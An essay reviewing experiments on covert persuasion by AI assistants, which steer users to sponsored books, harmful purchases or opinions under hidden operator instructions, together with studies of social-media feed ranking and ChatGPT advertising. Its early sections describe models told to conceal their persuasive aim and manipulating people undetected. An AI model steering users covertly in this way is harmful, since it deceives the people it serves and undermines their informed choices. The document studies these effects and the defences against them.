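After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Only 22.3 percent of people in the persuasion group reported bias, but 80.1 percent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9 percent in the table.

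The very low detection scores for placement, where the assistant merely put sponsored books first, are less worrying than those for concealed persuasion, because placement had little influence to notice. Only 14.6 percent of people in the concealed persuasion group reported bias, little more than the roughly one in ten implied by the published figures for placement. Yet the share of sponsored choices was 13.8 percentage points higher with concealed persuasion than with placement. It was still 20.5 points lower than with open persuasion, because the models wrote more even-handedly when they had to hide their aim.

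The labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and many people who had seen them still didn't identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the assistant's advice. Some people may also have thought that promotion announced in advance didn't count as bias. With about 400 people in each group, the study can't rule out that labels reduce sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed groups in February and the other three in January, so a small difference could come from who took part.

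### The book or a dollar

The researchers then let everyone choose between keeping the book and taking $1. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money.

That is a lot to conclude from the result. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet in every group more than 60 percent of people preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, so most of them can't have cared much about the book. The test could also miss real regret. If the extra 34 people in 100 whom the assistant persuaded were 10 percentage points less likely to keep their books, the rate for the whole group would fall by only 3.4 points, too little to detect reliably in groups of this size.

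Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group. It fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement group and by about 5 points in each persuasion group. If 35 people in 100 had kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they had apparently not learned everything they thought relevant from the labels.

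### Noticing without resisting

An earlier experiment suggests that people can notice steering and still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant favoured one novel for half of the participants and the other for the rest, and it had instructions not to lie. Participants then said which book they would buy.

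Reversing the instruction changed the choice of about 36 percent of participants. For example, if 68 percent chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant favoured it and 32 percent chose it when the assistant favoured the other book, the instruction accounts for the 36-point difference. The study had no group with a neutral assistant, so it can't show how far each instruction moved people from what they would have chosen unprompted. Werner and colleagues reasonably assume that such a group would have fallen between the other two.

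When asked, 61 percent of participants said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these knew which book it favoured. This is far more than the 22 percent in the newer study, but the researchers had made noticing easier. They told participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, gave them only two books to compare, and offered a possible bonus for a correct answer. The assistant still influenced the choices of people who noticed the steering. The effect seemed somewhat larger among those who didn't, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

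People who noticed the steering still followed the assistant, perhaps because most of what they knew about the books came from it. A reader who realised that it was pushing *Norwegian Wood* might still have heard far more about that book's attractions than about the other's, and discounting the enthusiasm wouldn't tell her what the assistant had left out.

### Harmful advice that seemed helpful

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so many were probably good choices. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that was bad for the person receiving it. The 233 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For instance, one tracker was cheap at first but needed a subscription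 that eventually took the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns.

Some participants had a neutral assistant, while others had one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular harmful option. In the financial situations, participants with the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 61 percent of cases. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3 and 35.8 percent, so the difference is between 26 and 33 points. In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3 percent with the manipulative assistant and 12.8 percent with the neutral one.

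Most participants still found the manipulative assistant helpful. In the financial situations, 86.8 percent said so, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. Only 13.2 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but the researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

A third version of the assistant also had a list of established manipulation tactics, and it did no more harm than the version without the list. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But the version without the list also had information on each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them. Still, the result suggests that banning a list of known tactics would not offer much protection.

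*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports that suspicion. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some of the assistants had a hidden harmful aim, some had a hidden benevolent one, and others had no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models' direct predictions of the shift did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but these account for at most a quarter of the variation between people. A replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found belief shifts of almost the same size.

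A user who watches for flattery or false urgency may therefore miss the steering in a calm, plausible answer, which can influence her just as much.

### Advertisements inside answers

Advertisements on a web page usually occupy their own space, but the chatbot that Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built for *GenAI Advertising* worked product mentions into its answers. They tested it with 179 people who thought they were assessing its personality. One condition had no advertisements, another had unlabelled ones, and the third had a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement.

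Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot to stop or explain the advertisements than clicked on the link, which suggests that users should be able to ask about a disclosure in a chat.

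Users rated the version with unlabelled advertisements on GPT-4o highest for helpfulness and credibility. Each version had only about 30 users, so the exact ranking means little, but there is no sign that the hidden advertisements put people off. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a later article for general readers, reported that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions, but people are not very reliable judges of what has influenced them.

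Advertisers also have a reason to prefer labels that readers overlook. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) notes that advertisements designed to look like editorial content work better when readers don't realize they are advertisements, and that some publishers therefore put the disclosure in small or faint lettering. The paper tests software that detects such advertisements in chatbot answers, which might help readers who can't spot them.

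### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without appearing to advise them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set to suggest continuations that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

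The same research group extended the work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reported that most participants were unaware of the bias. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

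Warning people about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling them about it afterwards. This surprised the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, because both methods had worked against misinformation in earlier research (quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. It attributes this to people partly writing the biased view themselves, since expressing an opinion can lead a person to adopt it. That can't be the whole explanation if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their minds.

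Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) help explain why few people object. Writers felt in control even when they accepted opinionated suggestions. Two read the first few suggestions carefully, agreed with them, and then began accepting new ones without reading to the end. People who work this way could easily reject any suggestion, but they have stopped checking whether they want to.

### Telling people what the assistant is for

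Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice in the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

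Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Almost everyone remembered the label, but it didn't reduce the shift, probably because at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Showing people the instructions cut the shift by about half, to 6.3 points. These people also argued back more in their minds and judged the conversation more manipulative.

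The remaining 6.3 points don't necessarily show a failure to resist, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and people can learn from someone they know is trying to persuade them. The experiment also can't separate the effects of disclosing the aim, the method and the concealment. And people may stop paying attention to such notices once they see them every day.

Explaining the influence as it happens may work better still. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that marks manipulative passages in a chatbot's replies, explains how they might affect the user and names the hidden incentive they could serve. In an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those with the interface changed their beliefs 78 percent less than those without it.

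In an early trial of an interface that exposed a chatbot's aim, people ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation but used short tags attached to individual messages. One participant said they had felt pushed without knowing how, a problem that a "Sponsored" label does not solve. But the researchers had designed both the chatbot and the interface. A company that wants to hide its aim is unlikely to install such a tool, and an outside tool would have to infer the aim from the conversation.

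These results don't show that sufficiently detailed disclosure always works, because the shopping study measured choices between books, while the two newer studies measured beliefs. A reader may see a "Sponsored" label, understand it, and take the book anyway because it looks good and costs her nothing. Someone who learns that a chatbot has been instructed to change her political views has more reason to resist.

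### Instructed models, small stakes and short conversations

Nearly all of these assistants steered people because researchers had set them up to do it. The experiments show what models can do for an operator with that aim, not how often commercial assistants do it. They also provide little evidence about whether an assistant would learn to steer people through training alone, which Williams and colleagues studied with simulated users.

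The stakes were also small, since participants chose a free e-book, named a book they would hypothetically buy, or rated products that didn't exist. People might check advice much more carefully before spending a month's wages, or they might rely on it more, because expensive purchases such as insurance are often harder to judge. In the financial situations Sabour and colleagues tested, people who trusted AI more seemed somewhat more likely to make harmful choices, though the evidence for this was weak.

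Most conversations lasted minutes, and the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards. Over months of use, an assistant could become more persuasive as people come to trust it and it has more information about them, or less persuasive as they notice the steering. The results probably understate what a real advertiser could achieve, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while an advertiser would try to promote each book to people likely to want it.

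### How easy it is to avoid

A nudge has to take little effort or money to avoid. If this means only that a person can easily choose something else, almost every assistant in these experiments meets the condition. The reader could swipe to the next book and the writer could keep typing, as easily as someone can reach past the fruit for the cake.

But the condition applies to the influence as well as to the option it favours. A default pension stops affecting an employee who opts out, but the people influenced by the AI assistants could not undo the influence simply by declining something. Those who noticed that the shopping assistant was promoting one novel were still more likely to choose it, and writers who learned about their assistant's bias afterwards kept their changed opinions.

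To undo the steering, the book buyer would have to replace what the assistant told her with information from another source. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up on the web, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have. Spending two minutes checking each of the five books in a row would take her ten minutes, and most people finished the whole study in about eleven. That much checking is a lot of trouble for a seven-dollar book, but it would be well worth it for a pension.

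The experiments also made it harder to leave. Werner and colleagues kept people in the conversation for ten minutes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges. Outside a laboratory, people can close the window if they suspect an assistant, but most of the shoppers suspected nothing. This kind of persuasion is therefore easy to avoid mainly for people who already know the assistant's goal, and usually only the operator can tell them.

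## Whether people endorse what they are shown

People may welcome influence that they can't easily avoid. A reader who has no idea how a feed picks her posts can still say whether she is glad to have seen them, which is close to Thaler and Sunstein's standard of being better off "as judged by themselves". Researchers have asked users of Twitter, now X, such questions. But what people click on, what they approve of and what changes them can all differ. For example, someone may reply to an infuriating post and wish she had never seen it, without changing her mind, while someone else may enjoy every post and slowly change his mind about a war.

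### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips before he notices. His host concludes that he loves them and refills the bowl, although he was hoping she would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, she might have been right to refill it. She means well and has seen exactly what he ate, but she can't tell from that what he wants.

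In this model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The impulsive side reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, she moves on to the next one before her considered side can decide whether to stop. Otherwise, her considered side makes that decision. It also decides whether she opens the app, knowing how her visits usually go.

Let *v* be the average value of a post to her considered side, and *W* the value of whatever else she could do in the same time. After each post, there is a probability *q* that her considered side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the post hooks her impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Her considered side stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she gets nothing from the posts, but impulse keeps her there for another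 *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs her *W*. This gives:

Average posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the value of a visit would be negative, she stays away. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the site makes its posts more and more moreish:

| Moreishness, *p* | Posts per visit | Value of a visit to her |
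| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

If a site measures only the length of her visits, that measure improves steadily until she deletes the app. Her visits are longest when *p* is about 0.91, at which point she sees 15 posts and the visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when only moreishness changes.

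The site could also have lengthened her visits by improving its posts. If *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* stays at zero, she sees ten posts on average and the value of her visit doubles to 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and *p* rises to about 0.83, she also sees ten posts, but the value falls to 5. So a system could predict every click correctly without revealing whether the site was serving her well. The model produces this result even though it assumes that the site's only aim is to make her happy.

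Her return visits give the site slightly more information, since her considered side decides whether to return. But she returns whenever a visit is worth more than nothing, so the site can't use her returns to distinguish a visit worth 1 from a visit worth 10.

Moreishness isn't always bad for her. If gripping posts are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that *v* rises from 3 to 3.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the best *p* for her is 0.5, where a visit is worth 11. Longer visits mean a happier user only up to that point, and visits are again longest where she gains nothing, at a *p* of about 0.93.

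The model treats her considered side as the real person, but Hausman's argument about the dieter and the epicure gives some reason to doubt this. The model also assumes that her tastes don't change. It shows only that clicks can mislead a well-meaning site, not that they do so on any actual feed.

### Asking people about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether it was political, how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

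Overall, participants said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones. The difference in ratings was 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). They rated the ranked political tweets lower than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

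The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, at 0.75 standard deviations. After reading ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. They also felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions of a feed that bring users back.

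An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), lists the accounts that gained and lost most from the ranking. Elon Musk's account gained by far the most, appearing 1,236 more times in the ranked timelines than in the chronological ones. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times and the *New York Times* 394 fewer.

The comparison with a chronological feed is useful because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. The comparison isn't perfect, since people also follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

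X has also changed its ranking since 2023. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users and compared the values expressed in posts with how much the ranking amplified those posts. They attribute the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that the problem begins with what people do in the moment, before any company exploits it.

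### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also sorted the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each person by that person's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person didn't mind and −1 if the person didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new timeline.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made people feel about either party.

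People may approve of a feed that rarely shows them the other side. Thaler and Sunstein's standard gives no grounds for objecting, because it concerns only whether the chooser is better off. But other citizens also have an interest in whether a voter hears the other side's arguments, and she can't approve the feed on their behalf.

It may be possible to reduce hostility without showing readers more from their own side. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and the reader's own side didn't become more prominent. A platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find polite posts by opponents that readers would welcome.

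Many platforms already use surveys in this way to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that predicted survey answers can help platforms keep users. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so platforms have much less survey data to learn from, and clicks still dominate the rankings. People may also give answers that make them look good. For example, someone might ask for more science and less gossip because she wishes those were her preferences.

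### Facebook counts meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said research had found passive viewing worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

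To rank posts by this goal, Facebook assigned points to interactions it could count. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points system, drawing on internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people knew each other. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook valued emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five likes because the extra step of choosing one suggested that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

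The online publisher BuzzFeed ran a post that year about things "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. It got 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If even half of those counted as significant, they were worth 240,000 points before multipliers, the same as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded divisiveness and that his company's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people.

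By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

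Facebook's researchers also heard from political parties that had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, but Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the ranking's heavy weight on reshares helped angry posts reach more people.

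The documents give another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and Facebook feared that people would eventually leave. More comments would help with that problem whether or not they benefited users, so a higher score couldn't show that users were better off.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped favouring civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Its integrity team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it if it noticeably lowered the company's score for meaningful social interactions.

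Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any optimization and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders. He may be right about their motives, but the ranking used the points, so the same arguments would have ranked highly no matter how sincerely Zuckerberg wanted people to be happier.

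### Switching the ranking on and off

During the 2020 US election, Guess and other academics worked with Meta to test whether ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram change people's political views. They gave some users chronological feeds instead and measured their attitudes over up to three months. The political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that varied how much people saw from like-minded sources also found no effect.

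Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on and of switching it off. They recruited 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

The ranked feed moved some of these users towards conservative positions. Among those who switched to it, 25 percent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and put more weight on issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Their engagement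 rose, but their satisfaction with life, party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties didn't change significantly.

Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. About three times as many people took part in this comparison, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

The accounts people follow probably explain part of it. X's ranking showed users fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more accounts of conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the ranking off kept the accounts they already followed, including any they had found through it. But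 people who chose the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

### Two degrees warmer

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much people saw of posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. In the experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign, and a language model identified these posts in their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension moved the posts down for some people and added more of them for others, for a week. Comparison groups kept their usual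 feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees. The researchers compare changes of this size to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true increase could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 degrees.

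People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time on X didn't change significantly, so a platform could perhaps show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team hadn't removed any posts, partly because removal might raise concerns about censorship. The new order changed how participants felt about their opponents, but most had no chance to approve or disapprove of it.

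### Why the political results differ

The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced whom they followed, switching it off might have come too late to change their views, as on X. This is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the effect of moving people to a ranked feed on other platforms. X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020, and probably a different mix of posts.

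That doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings towards the other party when Gauthier and colleagues found none. One likely reason is that Piccardi's reranking was much more precise. It cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, whereas switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes the news, jokes and politics together. Timing may matter too. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after each tweet, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week of reranking, so either effect might fade.

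Opinions about current events also seem easier to change than party loyalties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. That would explain how a feed could change people's views on Ukraine but not which party they support.

All three experiments changed the feeds of a limited group while everyone else's stayed the same, so they can't detect effects like the one in Poland, where a party apparently became nastier because of a formula that applied to everybody. If a ranking makes politicians and publishers angrier, their posts will be angrier in the chronological feed too, and a comparison of the two feeds will miss this effect.

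Asking people what they want to see can't reveal whether a feed has changed them either. If X shows a man posts by activists and he comes to share their views, he will probably ask for more of their posts, much as the podcast listener was grateful to her app.

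## What AI assistants are built to promote

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. Social media companies have long relied on advertising, but OpenAI had earned its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers. Advertising gives the company a new reason to care how often people come back and what they do after reading an answer. OpenAI promises that the advertisements do not influence the answers. That promise rules out some kinds of steering, but answers also depend on what a company rewards in training, what instructions it gives the model and what the model reads while answering.

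### Advertisements below the answer

The first test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the more expensive plans and the business plans carry no ads. The company also excludes accounts it believes belong to people under 18 and does not place ads near conversations about health or politics. Someone who asks for Mexican recipes for a dinner party might see a labelled ad for hot sauce below the recipes.

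In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to optimize answers for what is most helpful to the user, and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its question-and-answer page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user chooses to share it.

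ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August 31 it had reached more than 40 countries and was bringing in $1 billion a year, at its current rate, from tens of thousands of advertisers. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by then, so this was about a dollar per user per year, though many users saw no advertisements.

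An auction determines which advertisement appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays only what it needed to match the runner-up. Suppose a furniture shop bids $5 a click with a relevance of 2, and a mattress maker bids $3 with a relevance of 5. Their scores are 10 and 15, so the mattress maker wins. It pays $2 a click, because a $2 bid would have matched the shop's score.

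OpenAI tells advertisers that the system aims to maximize both their value and the user's. When one advertisement is worth more to advertisers and another is worth more to the user, somebody has to decide how much each side's value counts. Advertisers can also pay for the system to look for people likely to complete a purchase. Such a system gets credit for a customer who would have bought the mattress anyway, as the bookshop's recommendations did.

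Although advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers, the advertising system may use the whole conversation, including those answers, to choose advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction. With personalisation on, the system can also use past chats and memories. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a screen that asks people to opt in before this starts, although the American test used past chats from the beginning.

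People on the Free plan can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools. In Burr and colleagues' terms, this is a trade. But when someone on the ad-free version runs out of messages, ChatGPT may show a banner with a "Show ads" option. This offers the trade again when the person is most likely to accept it.

### Who sees the advertisements

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), discusses a large-scale analysis of who gets these advertisements. The three had published the study in August with Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts, using neighbourhood characteristics to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. From 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations,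 they collected 3,602 advertisements by 191 advertisers, or fewer than three advertisements per hundred conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57 percent of them.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get advertisements. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, the odds are multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36 (the published ratio is rounded, so this could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47). At 0.36, if 4 percent of the poorer account's conversations carried an advertisement, only about 1.5 percent of the richer account's would. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

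The study can't explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, or the simulated people may have had different kinds of conversations. The gap is probably wider among real users, because wealthier people can more easily afford a plan without advertisements.

The researchers also found that the advertisements were clearly separated from ChatGPT's text. People chose sponsored books far more often when Salvi and colleagues' assistant argued for them than when it merely listed them first. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its advertisements are much closer to the books that were merely listed first.

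*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a larger check by SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools, covering 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. The 1-in-4 rate is far higher than in the simulated accounts, presumably because every prompt was about something to buy. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63 percent of cases where an ad appeared, compared with 11.53 percent in Google's AI Mode.

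The low figure is consistent with OpenAI's promise but doesn't prove that OpenAI kept it, because an answer can favour a company without citing its website. A well-known retailer may both buy advertisements and have pages worth citing, so Google's higher figure isn't evidence of influence. To detect influence, one would have to know what the answer would have been if the company had not paid.

### Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic

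Google put advertisements into AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and into eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google denied any current plans for advertisements in its Gemini assistant two days before OpenAI announced its own. By spring, Search Engine Land noted that Google was not ruling out advertisements in Gemini. Microsoft sells advertisements inside its Copilot assistant. The search company Perplexity has abandoned advertising, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide.

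Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, announced on February 4, 2026, that "Claude will remain ad-free". Vice quotes the company's promise that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses and that Claude would not include product placements users hadn't asked for. *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company planned to rely on subscriptions and business customers.

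Anthropic objected to advertising in AI assistants partly because people tell an assistant private things that they would not type into a search box. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with advertising has a possible sale to consider as well as the causes. Anthropic objected even to advertisements kept separate from the answer, because they give a company a reason to increase how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one.

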